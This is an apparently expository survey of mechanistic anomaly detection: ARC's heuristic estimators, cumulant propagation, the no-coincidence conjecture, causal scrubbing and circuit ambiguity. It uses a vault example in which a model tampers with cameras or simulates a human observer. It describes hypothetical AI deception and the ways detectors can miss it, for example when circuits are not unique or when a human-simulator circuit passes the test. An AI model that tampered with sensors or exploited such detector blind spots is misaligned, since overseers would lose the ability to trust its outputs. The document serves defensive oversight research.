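- If one of the arguments proves that Y is not negative, the estimate is not negative either.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

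The fourth and sixth are informal, since "irrelevant" and "relates" have no precise definitions. Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator that met all six. They show that a simple candidate fails, the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that the arguments have proved possible for a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so they add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each as 1/2, for a total of 2. The presumption of independence estimates each as 1/4, for the correct total of 1.

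The condition on sums matters most for detecting anomalies. If the estimates for the parts of π did not add up to the estimate for the whole, the share that a sub-explanation leaves unexplained would have no clear meaning.

### Layer by layer through a network

The crudest way to apply this to a computation is to treat all its intermediate values as independent. In the paper's example, a small logic circuit with three random input bits, this gives an estimated probability of 30/64, or about 47%, that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input and so tend to agree.

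Cumulant propagation reduces such errors by carrying relations forward along with averages. Cumulants are summary statistics of one or more varying quantities. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its average, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure relations among larger groups, and they are all zero if the quantities follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve and its many-dimensional versions). For two quantities,

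E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

so presuming independence amounts to setting the covariance to zero. Cumulant propagation extends this by tracking cumulants up to some chosen order and setting the rest to zero. For a network built from alternating layers of weights and activation functions, it works as follows:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, the variances are 1 and everything else is zero.
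2. At a layer of weights, where the network forms weighted sums, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. This step adds no error.
3. At an activation function, which bends each sum in some way, approximate the function by a polynomial and use that to calculate the cumulants of the results, up to the chosen order.
4. Continue to the last layer. The first-order cumulant there is the estimate of the network's average output.

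ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this as alternating between "deduction", which carries out one step of the computation exactly, and "projection", which simplifies the result. Without projection, the description of the activations would grow exponentially.

A small made-up network shows what the extra bookkeeping achieves. It has two independent Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another passes on x₁. Both then apply ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network subtracts the second result from the first and applies ReLU again.

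After the first ReLU, the two neurons average 0.564 and 0.399, so their difference averages 0.165. The average after the second ReLU also depends on how much the difference varies. If we treat the neurons as independent, the variance of the difference is 1.02 and the estimated average output is 0.49. But both neurons depend on x₁, which gives them a covariance of 0.31. Including that covariance lowers the variance to 0.40 and the estimate to 0.34. The true average is 0.28. The remaining error comes from treating the difference as Gaussian, and third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far the difference departs from a Gaussian.

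### The same readings from two causes

We can now return to the vault and ask what it means for a correlation to hold "for the usual reason" on one input. The following example is hypothetical, and much simpler than any real model. A model predicts the readings of two cameras:

c₁ = s + t₁ and c₂ = s + t₂.

Here s is the state of the diamond, and t₁ and t₂ are the effects of tampering on each camera. All three average zero. On the trusted data, s has variance 1 and is unrelated to tampering, while t₁ and t₂ have a covariance of 0.0001. This would happen if someone shifted both readings by 2 on one input in 40,000, up as often as down.

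The behaviour to explain is that the two readings go together. Since both average zero, their covariance is the average of their product, and we can write the product out:

c₁c₂ = s² + s·t₁ + s·t₂ + t₁·t₂.

With no arguments, an estimator treats the cameras as unrelated and estimates the average product as 0. If it is given the argument that both readings contain s, the first term contributes the variance of s, which is 1. Nothing in the argument relates s to tampering, or tampering on one camera to tampering on the other, so the other three terms contribute 0. The estimate is 1 and the true average is 1.0001, so s explains 99.99% of the covariance. A complete π would add that tampering tends to affect both cameras together, which accounts for the remaining 0.01%. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the part of π that mentions only s is admissible.

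Suppose the model predicts the same readings, (2, 2), on two new inputs but computes them differently. On the first input, the diamond's state s is 2 and there is no tampering. On the second, s is 0 and tampering has added 2 to both readings. The table adds two mixed cases with the same readings.

| Input | s | t₁ and t₂ | s² | s·t₁ + s·t₂ | t₁·t₂ | Product of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
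| No tampering | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Tampering only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both, same direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both, opposite directions | 3 | −1 | 9 | −6 | 1 | 4 |

A correlation is an average of products, one from each input, so a single input has no correlation of its own. But the argument that explains the average also splits each product into terms, so we can measure how much of a new input's product comes from the term that explains nearly all of the average. That term, s², supplies all of the 4 when there is no tampering and none of it when there is only tampering. In the second case, an admissible sub-explanation fails to account for the readings, so the rule flags the input.

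The mixed cases are less clear. When s and the tampering both equal 1, the s² term supplies a quarter of the product, and half comes from terms that average zero on the trusted data and so don't help explain the covariance. When they act in opposite directions, the s² term is more than twice the total. Flagging any large gap between the estimate from s and the actual product, in either direction, seems reasonable, but it is an extra choice that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

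The example also leaves out most of the difficulty by naming s in advance. In a real network, π would have to specify which combination of activations plays the role of s and how to calculate it on a new input. How much detail this requires is a separate problem, and so is an input on which something new has made s equal to 2.

### Errors that nobody should be able to predict

Christiano and colleagues use an estimator to make the comparison that Neyman described, between a network's predicted and actual performance on a new input. Let L be the loss, a number that is low when the network does well. Without arguments, the estimator should expect the high loss of a network with random weights, so Π has to contain enough to bring the estimated average loss on the trusted data down to its true, low value. For a new input x* on which the loss is also low, the prediction is

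G(L(x*) | Π).

The method flags the input if this estimate is high. The paper's example is an AI that manages someone's finances. It gets a low loss on trusted data by making sound decisions, but it gets a low loss on x* by laundering money in a way the loss function misses. Arguments about sound decisions would not predict the low loss on x*.

This works only if a gap between the estimate and the actual loss comes from a mechanism that Π leaves out. If the gap arises because the estimator made poor use of the arguments it had, the alarm is false. That is a good reason to want an estimator that cannot predict its own errors, which is the central property in the 2024 paper. An estimator should already have corrected for any error it could predict.

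The paper gives two formal versions. The first, iterated estimation, concerns a set of arguments Π and a smaller set Π′ within it:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, let Π′ be empty and let Π contain the proof about √101. The later estimate will be 85.5 plus a digit from 0 to 9. Before the proof arrives, the expected value of that digit is 4.5, so the best estimate of the later estimate is 90, which is also the present estimate. The second version, error orthogonality, requires the error in estimating Y to be uncorrelated, according to the estimator, with its estimate of any other quantity X from the same arguments or fewer. If the two were correlated, adding a suitable multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

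Both versions require the estimator to estimate its own output, so an algorithm could satisfy iterated estimation by treating expressions of this form as a special case, without handling arguments any better. It may also be hard to tell whether a given algorithm has either property. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a more objective substitute, which they call accuracy. They choose a distribution of problems and require that the estimator's errors over it average to zero and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictions.

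This ran into the different problem of how to combine several partial arguments. The permanent of a square matrix is a good example. You calculate it by picking one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The row totals, the column totals and the grand total each give a rough estimate, and linear regression combines the three into one accurate estimate. But for a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the combined estimate is negative, even though a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Another natural formula, which multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the grand-total estimate, avoids negative values for such matrices but is no longer accurate in the required sense.

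Christiano and colleagues also object that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. They conclude that some property of this kind should exist, but they have none to propose. This is a serious gap for anomaly detection, since π for a large network would contain a great many partial arguments. Without a sound way to merge them, it is unclear what prediction they jointly support for a new input.

### Whether every pattern has a reason

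All of this assumes that there is an argument to find. A network might in principle perform well only because billions of weights happen to combine in the right way. There would then be no π for its behaviour on the trusted data, and the test could not be applied. ARC's case against this possibility rests on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle: when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the decimal digits of the circle constant 3.14159… were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

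ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about logic circuits. The circuits turn 3n bits into 3n bits and are built from reversible gates. An input that ends in n zeros is a hit if its output also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending, and if the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each would be a hit with probability 1/2ⁿ, so we would expect about 2ⁿ hits. For n = 10 this is about a thousand, and the chance of no hits is around e⁻¹⁰²⁴.

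Some circuits do have no hits, and for obvious reasons. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that there is always some such reason and that it can fit into a short text. More exactly, there should be a fast checking algorithm that reads a circuit and a text π. For every circuit without hits, some reasonably short π makes the algorithm accept. For 99% of random circuits, no such π does. ("Fast" and "short" mean that time and length grow at most as a fixed power of the circuit's size.)

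If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would give every true statement of the form "no input does this" a short proof. ARC's version is weaker. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern has a probability of about 1/e, or 37%, of having no hits. The checker has to accept the circuits like this that have no hits, and it can't tell them from the others, so it will also accept some that do have hits. An explanation in this sense makes a pattern unsurprising without guaranteeing it, which is also what ARC wants from a heuristic explanation of a network.

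An earlier formulation was about circuits that output 1 on every input. ARC dropped it partly because a checker could succeed without any π by trying a few random inputs, which would give good evidence for the pattern but no reason for it.

No proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have appeared by late 2026. ARC suspects that the conjecture may be impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit avoids hits by pure luck. A refutation would be more informative, because ARC has written that it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for neural networks, which are closer to the intended application, and takes no position on whether it is true. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence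 Conjecture* proves that a slightly weaker form of the conjecture, together with an additional assumption, implies much stronger forms.

Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only part of what anomaly detection requires. Its checker accepts or rejects an explanation for a whole circuit. The conjecture doesn't specify how to divide that explanation into mechanisms, or how to determine whether two outputs depend on the same one. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the short π, only that one exists.

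### What exists in 2026

In 2025 ARC chose the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the "matching sampling principle". Under this principle, every type of network should have an estimator that is as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, when given a suitable explanation at most about as long as the network itself. The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it works from the network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

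ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose that a crude argument gives 0 as a function's average output, and that the function then returns 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator for a function of n bits should return 100/2ⁿ, because the tests cover only a hundred of the 2ⁿ inputs and no argument connects those to the rest. If the function really does always return 1, the estimator can reach the right answer only through an argument that explains why. This makes the estimate of 100/2ⁿ look perverse, but the test for anomalies needs such an argument.

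ARC reported in the same post that it had matched sampling on several random problems, such as estimating the share of directions that lie on the positive side of every plane in a random set of planes through the origin. The main result came in May 2026, when *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied cumulant propagation to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain type of network described above, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The algorithm estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input.

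For networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, they prove that sampling takes time proportional to w²/δ² to reach a typical error of δ, where w is the width, the number of neurons per layer. They also prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to w/δ² when δ is small enough. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy.

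Cumulant propagation had a larger advantage over sampling for rare events. Sampling N inputs is almost useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30% (Hilton, 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*).

These are real gains, but we learn little about mechanisms from them. A network with random weights has not learned anything, so there is no surprising performance to explain, and ARC notes that in this setting π might as well be empty. Hilton compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much harder. Even for random networks, the current methods break down as depth increases, as ARC acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*,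 which opened a public contest for better methods.

In a wide random network the low-order cumulants matter most, so cumulant propagation can drop the others with little harm. Training can make high-order relations large, and dropping them can then make the estimate inaccurate. In 2025 ARC studied a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer of weights is trained, and it did not expect cumulant propagation to work there. It planned instead to supply the important relations as π and learn them alongside the weights. This plan is the closest the programme has come to using an explanation of something learned, and ARC had made only partial progress on it.

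The definition of "the same reason" has advanced less. In June 2026, Michael Winer, an ARC researcher who worked on the May result, published his overview of the agenda, which includes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. That work is still mostly set aside and lacks a well-defined conjecture. Winer says he can't begin to describe how the method would work and doubts that any of his colleagues can, though many of them remain optimistic that it is possible.

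Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in August 2026, still expects that explanations of observable patterns will let people define loss functions in terms of what causes those patterns (*Returning to ARC*, 2026). For the two cameras, such a loss function might reward good readings only to the extent that s produced them. He says ARC has not developed the idea much recently because he thinks the bottleneck will be finding explanations at all. He considers it very likely that good explanations exist for everything computers do, but puts the chance that finding them is practical for neural networks below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

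## A circuit found on trusted data: the explanation as a part of the network

ARC's estimators have so far worked mainly on networks with random weights. For trained networks, a more practical way to write down π is to point to a part of the network. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as neurons and the connections between them, that leads from the inputs to the output. If a circuit is enough to produce the trusted behaviour, it can serve as the reference explanation. For a new input, we then ask whether the same circuit is still enough to produce the output.

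### The part that nobody studied

Erik Jenner, who works on an experimental version of mechanistic anomaly detection, illustrated this in 2024 with a toy network for the vault. A thief can put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The network first computes which of three states the vault will be in: the diamond is safe, it is gone but a screen hides this, or it is gone and there is no screen. It then predicts the camera image from that state. The first two states give the same image, so the output doesn't show which of them the network computed.

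Suppose researchers study this network only on plans that they wrote themselves and know to be free of tampering. They find that one unit, which is active when the diamond is safe, leads to a picture of a diamond, and that another leads to a picture of an empty stand. They leave the network's other parts out of the circuit because those parts never affect the output on these plans.

On a new input without tampering, each value in the circuit follows from the values before it. When there is a screen, the unit for "safe" is off, but the network predicts a picture of a diamond. No step in the circuit leads to that picture, so a part outside the circuit must have produced it. The researchers can tell this without knowing that anyone could use a screen.

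They also don't need to know what the units inside the circuit stand for. If we erase the labels "safe" and "empty stand", the same step is still unexplained. Jenner sees this as the difference between mechanistic anomaly detection and mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers networks so that people can understand them. Anomaly detection needs only a list of the components in the circuit, and getting that list may be much easier than finding out what they mean.

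In the toy network, it is obvious which parts do nothing on honest inputs, but in a real network almost every component is somewhat active on every input. Researchers therefore need a way to test whether a circuit is enough.

### Replacing what should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, describes a way to test a hypothesis about which components matter for some behaviour and what each of them computes. In Redwood's example, the input is three numbers. Component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D combines the two answers with OR, giving "true" if at least one of them is true. According to the hypothesis, the third number and another component, C, don't matter.

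If this is right, many values inside the network are interchangeable. The test swaps as many of them as the hypothesis allows:

1. Pick an input from the dataset and work backwards from the output.
2. For a component that matters, use its value on another input where, according to the hypothesis, it computes the same thing. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's value on one can replace its value on the other.
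3. For a component that doesn't matter, use its value on a randomly chosen input.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into the components that matter, until you reach the inputs. Then compute the output from the swapped values.
5. Repeat this many times and average the loss.

The score is the share of the network's performance that survives:

recovered loss = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100%.

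L_model is the network's ordinary loss, and L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, which makes them unrelated to the network's outputs. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and one that explains nothing scores about 0%.

Redwood Research prefers to replace the values of unimportant components with their values on other inputs, although setting them to zero or to their average would be simpler. Values from other inputs keep each component within its usual range and remove only its connection to the present input. A component may never take the value zero in normal use, so setting it to zero may make the network fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

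Redwood tried the method on a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that had learned to tell whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two fairly detailed hypotheses about the network recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, and a hypothesis that combined them recovered 72%. More specific claims permit more swaps, so they are easier to refute. The 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because it corresponds to a loss of 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave the overall frequency of balanced strings would do better, with a loss of 0.57.

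The other test concerned induction, in which a language model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. The textbook account of induction recovered only 35% in a two-layer model. With several additions, it recovered 86%.

These numbers are a problem for using a circuit as π. The tolerance in the glider example was 0.1% or less, while the better of these hypotheses leaves 14% of the performance unexplained. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the tolerance measures how often something happens and the 14% measures loss. Still, the unexplained 14% could easily hide a rare mechanism, and the circuit would also fail to reproduce many ordinary outputs.

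Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote in the comments that he doubts anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. He says the method helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. His doubt seems to be about explanations that people can understand, and Redwood had listed eliciting latent knowledge among the uses that don't require this. So his doubt may be too pessimistic for anomaly detection, although a circuit without labels must still pass the same kind of test.

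### The test on a new input

To detect anomalies, Jenner suggests searching for a circuit that recovers most of the loss on the trusted data, then keeping it fixed. For a new input x*, we leave the circuit's components as they are and replace everything else with values from trusted inputs. If this preserves the output, the circuit accounts for it. Otherwise, we flag x*.

A circuit without labels allows only the swaps in step 3, because step 2 needs a statement of what each component computes. The replacement values also have to come from trusted inputs. If some came from untrusted inputs, a swap could bring in the effect of tampering from another input.

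A hypothetical network has a single OR gate with inputs A and B. A is 1 when the network represents the diamond as being on its stand, and B is 1 when the network represents a screen with a picture of the diamond. The output, "the camera will show a diamond", is A OR B. The trusted data contains no screens, so B is always 0. If we take A alone as the circuit, replacing B with its value on another trusted input doesn't change the output, and the circuit recovers 100% of the loss.

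Suppose the output is 1 on two new inputs. On the first, the diamond is on its stand, so A is 1 and B is 0. Replacing B with a trusted value leaves the output at 1, so x* passes. On the second, a thief has taken the diamond and put up a screen, so A is 0 and B is 1. The replacement sets B to 0 and the output drops to 0, so we flag x*.

If someone puts a screen in front of a diamond that is still there, A and B are both 1. The output stays the same without B, so it passes the test. The explanation in terms of atoms and light was stricter, because it could not account for footage from a doctored camera even when the diamond was safe. A circuit test checks only whether the usual part of the network would have been enough to produce the output. Here it would have been, even though the camera was showing the screen instead of the diamond.

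A and B together are also a circuit. It too recovers 100% of the loss on the trusted data, because nothing is left to replace. For the same reason, it passes every new input, including the one with the stolen diamond. The two circuits give the same results on all the trusted data but differ on the theft. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* warns more generally that the method can fail to reject a hypothesis that is not specific enough.

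In this case we can prefer the smaller circuit. ARC's rule that any admissible part of π may raise the alarm has the same effect, since A alone is part of the larger circuit and fails on the theft.

### Too many circuits

Choosing the smallest circuit works only if there is a single smallest circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough that they could test every circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Then they listed every circuit in it, ran each with all other neurons and connections deleted, and kept those that made no errors.

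There were 85 such circuits. Next they looked for ways to read each one as a set of logic gates, assigning each neuron a gate consistent with its activations. On average a circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and looking for places in the network that behave like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when one intervenes on those steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

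When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. These figures are undercounts because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits for this comparison.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, which may partly explain why so many circuits fit. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Richer trusted data may therefore narrow the choice, but many circuits still fit in their one larger example, a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They examined its last few layers, which had only three neurons each before the output, and found 3,209 circuits in those layers alone that reproduced the layers' behaviour.

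Many of these circuits may differ in ways that never matter, but anomaly detection suffers when two of them give different answers about x*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a minimal network in which this can happen. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is A OR B. Either copy is enough on its own, so there are two smallest circuits. Swapping the names A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that treats the copies alike ranks the two circuits equally.

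We can apply this network to the vault example. Let A be 1 when the diamond is on its stand, and let B be 1 when the cameras' memory holds a recent picture of the diamond. A and B are always equal on the trusted data. To test a circuit, we set the component outside it to 0.

| Input | A | B | Output | Circuit A alone | Circuit B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond on its stand | 1 | 1 | 1 | output survives | output survives |
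| Trusted, diamond gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | output survives | output survives |
| New: thief makes the cameras replay their memory | 0 | 1 | 1 | flag | pass |
| New: diamond on its stand, memory just wiped | 1 | 0 | 1 | pass | flag |

Only circuit A gives the answers that the owner wants, but the trusted data give us no reason to prefer it. If we flag an input when either circuit fails, we catch the thief but also raise a false alarm whenever someone wipes the memory. If we flag only when both circuits fail, both new inputs pass.

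Redwood's kind of replacement does remove the tie. Suppose we keep A and give B its value on a random trusted input. When the diamond is gone, B will often be 1, which makes the output wrong. So A alone fails the test on the trusted data, and by the same argument so does B alone. Only the circuit with both components passes the test, and that circuit does not flag the thief.

More varied interventions can show that both copies affect the output. If we set A to 1 on an input where it would be 0, the output changes, and a description that mentions only B doesn't predict this change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that adding such interventions singles out the pair as the complete description of its example. However, a complete description doesn't determine which copy should count as the normal reason. In a large network, we also don't know in advance which interventions would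 separate the pathways.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that there are several incompatible explanations, since they can be equally useful for prediction or control. For anomaly detection, it matters whenever the explanations disagree about x*. A detector could use many circuits and report how many of them fail, which would show the disagreement, but it would then need a rule for handling it.

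### From active parts to active mechanisms

So far a circuit has been a list of components. Many interpretability methods instead list features, the things a network represents, and find which are active on an input. Neither list shows how the network gets from one item to the next. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that researchers have learned a lot about networks' intermediate representations but little about how the weights compute with them. Existing methods usually approximate a layer with a simpler function of a different form. This makes it hard to predict how the network will behave on inputs unlike those researchers studied, and x* may be such an input.

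Two inputs could activate the same features while the network connects those features in different ways. A list of active features would be identical for both inputs, so it would not be enough to show that their outputs arise "for the same reason."

Parameter decomposition tries to find mechanisms in the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector, and each mechanism as a vector in the same space. Such a vector can cover many neurons, so a mechanism doesn't have to coincide with a single neuron or layer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explicitly defines a network's mechanisms as a set of these vectors that is faithful, minimal and simple.

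Bushnaq and colleagues split the first of these requirements in two, so their method trains the parts to have four properties:

- They add up to the network's actual weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Any selection that includes the needed parts is enough to produce the output.
- Each part uses as little computational machinery as possible.

In practice they split every weight matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices,

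W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns.

The third property is the most demanding. The output has to stay the same when we remove any combination of the unneeded parts, or weaken them by any amount, not just when we remove them all together. Nobody can try every combination, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tested random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combinations that change the output most. Redwood had suggested a similar search for causal scrubbing, with an adversary that looks for whatever a hypothesis has left out.

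This should also help with the thousand kinds of glider. Interpretability methods often split one feature into many narrower versions, and a detector built on them could treat each version as a rare mechanism. Suppose a decomposition contained two near-copies of one part, each supposedly needed on different inputs. If both copies had an effect on the same input, the output with one of them would differ from the output with both, which would violate the third property. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting than in the methods they used for comparison.

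They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the parts had a recognisable role, including some that spread across several standard units of the attention layers, which move information between words. They traced how the parts interact when the model closes a bracket or chooses between "his" and "her", and they edited some parts by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. This is good evidence that the parts contribute to the model's computation, though the model is tiny by 2026 standards.

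A detector could record which parts the network needs on trusted data and flag any input that needs another. Those parts would be closer to the intended meaning of "mechanism" than a list of neurons, but some of the earlier difficulties remain. In the network with two copies, either copy can still count as the needed one, because the output stays the same as long as that copy is left in place. Bushnaq and colleagues also need a separate step to group their simple matrices into full mechanisms that span several layers, and this grouping affects granularity. They note that one would first have to accept that larger networks have true mechanisms.

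### When the circuit models the observer

Even a unique and complete circuit could be the wrong one to trust. A reader of Jenner's post raised the central problem of ELK, which is that a network may answer by predicting what a person would conclude from the evidence. The circuit search would then find this human simulator.

When a thief puts up a screen, such a network computes footage that shows a diamond, predicts that a person watching it would think the diamond is safe, and answers yes. If the circuit starts from the footage, every step in it happens as usual, so the test does not flag the answer.

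A circuit that went further back might still catch the thief if the network has parts that it uses only for screens. But there may be no such parts if the network computes the appearance of screens and diamonds with the same general machinery for light and surfaces. The reader noted that someone who understood the circuit might notice that it models a person, but the method was meant to work without that kind of understanding.

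Jenner agreed that this was an important difficulty and that he had glossed over it. He distinguished two uses of the method. In the first, people can determine with enough effort whether tampering took place. They can then build a trusted set so broad that they don't mind flagging everything outside it, and use the detector mainly against rare, high-stakes failures. A human simulator is less of a problem here, because people can check the difficult cases and include the honest ones in the trusted data.

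In the second case, the new inputs are too complex for people to check at all, and the detector has to generalise from easy trusted inputs to hard ones. Jenner accepts that this needs something extra, which could be interpretability after all, or a training method that relies on assumptions about which solutions networks tend to learn. He is far from confident that such a training method would work, but he considers it more promising than training a model in the ordinary way and hoping for an honest answer.

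## A defence never seen in training: when the definition is too fine

In the vault thefts, the footage looked right although something was wrong, and the test had to detect this. The test can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose nobody attacked the vault in any of the trusted cases. Then a robber comes, and the AI stops him with a defence that nobody has seen before. The cameras are working and the diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the test raises the same alarm as it would for a doctored camera.

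### Three ways for a diamond to look safe

In the appendix to its 2022 proposal, ARC lists three causal paths that end in the same footage:

- On a quiet night, nobody tries to steal the diamond, so it stays on its stand and the cameras show it.
- In a foiled theft, somebody tries to steal it and a clever defence stops them, so it stays on its stand and the cameras show it.
- With tampering, a robber takes the diamond and makes the cameras show it anyway.

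The owner wants to separate tampering from quiet nights and foiled thefts. Since the footage is the same in all three cases, the test has to rely on the events behind it. Those events also differ between a foiled theft and a quiet night, so a test fine enough to tell tampering from a foiled theft can probably tell a foiled theft from a quiet night as well. If the trusted data consists of quiet nights, the reference explanation π describes only how those lead to pictures of a diamond. Foiled thefts and tampering both fall outside π, and nothing in π indicates that foiled thefts are harmless, so the detection "may work too well", as ARC puts it, and flag both.

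Changing the tolerance ε does not help here, although it did with the thousand kinds of glider. The new defence explains none of the trusted behaviour, so a sub-explanation that leaves it out is admissible even if ε is zero.

The owner could add foiled thefts to the trusted data, which should work for defences that people already know. The glider gun shows why this may not work for new ones. The rule flags a gun's gliders because they were not in the starting grid. ARC accepts that a glider gun is an anomaly, but the scientists wanted to detect gliders, not anomalies. If they had some runs with guns, they could require every sub-explanation to cover those runs too. However, guns might appear only in worlds with complex AI systems. Those systems could also tamper with the sensors, so nobody could be sure which runs were clean. Similarly, an AI that can invent a new defence for the vault may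 also be able to invent a new way to fool the owner.

### Where the histories of two sensors meet

In both examples, π covers a whole chain of events, but people care about only one part of it. The scientists care whether a glider crossed from A to B, not how it formed, and the owner cares whether the diamond is there, not whether anyone tried to steal it.

With a single sensor, ARC sees no way to pick out the right link in the chain, because every link leads to the same reading. A second sensor helps. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate and a camera points at it. On a quiet night and in a foiled theft, different events leave the diamond in place, but its presence then makes both readings normal, through separate paths to the camera and the plate. With tampering, the robber has to tamper with both the camera and the plate, and neither reading depends on the diamond. ARC's idea is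 to define "the diamond is safe" as the latest common cause of the two normal readings, meaning the last link in the chain that affects both.

To make this into a test, ARC adds two conditions to the ones that a sub-explanation already has to meet. It must now:

- explain all but a fraction ε of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted data;
- account for the first sensor's reading on the new input;
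- account for the second sensor's reading on the new input.

Of the sub-explanations that do all this, the test still picks the one that explains the least of the sensors' agreement on the new input. It flags the input if that sub-explanation leaves the agreement unexplained.

When a glider comes from a gun, a sub-explanation that accounts for B firing on this run has to include the fact that a glider passed A and met no debris. To explain the trusted runs, it also has to include the rule that such a glider sets off B 100 steps later. Together, the fact and the rule imply the A-B pattern, so no sub-explanation can meet the conditions and leave the pattern out. If two unrelated gliders set off the sensors, a sub-explanation can use one glider for A and the other for B without implying that the firings are connected, so the test still flags that run.

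ARC hopes the same repair would handle a glider that reaches B only because machinery clears the debris ahead of it. The repair would also be needed for a strawberry picked by a robot, if people had picked all the earlier ones. The robot is a new reason for the berry to be in front of the camera, but the berry's colour, seeds and flavour still occur together for the old reason.

### The two cameras with a defence

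We can check the repair with the two cameras whose readings were c₁ = s + t₁ and c₂ = s + t₂. Split the state of the diamond into two parts:

s = n + d.

Here n is what the state would have been without any defence, and d is the difference the AI's defence makes. On the trusted data d is always 0, n has variance 1, and tampering contributes a covariance of 0.0001, as before.

Since d is always 0 there, n explains the same 99.99% of the covariance that s did, so an admissible sub-explanation can use n alone. In a foiled theft with n = 0, d = 2 and no tampering, both readings are 2 and their product is 4, but n² is 0. The sub-explanation accounts for none of the agreement, so the original rule flags the defence.

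For the repaired rule, think of π as a set of links that a sub-explanation can keep or drop:

- n affects s.
- d affects s.
- s affects both readings, and variation in s makes them vary together.
- t₁ affects c₁, and t₂ affects c₂.
- t₁ and t₂ vary together, which makes the readings vary together.

To explain the trusted data, every sub-explanation must keep the link from n to s and the links from s to the readings. It can drop any other link unless the new input requires it. When we add up how much of the product a sub-explanation explains, we count a term only if the sub-explanation has kept the link that makes the readings vary together through that term.

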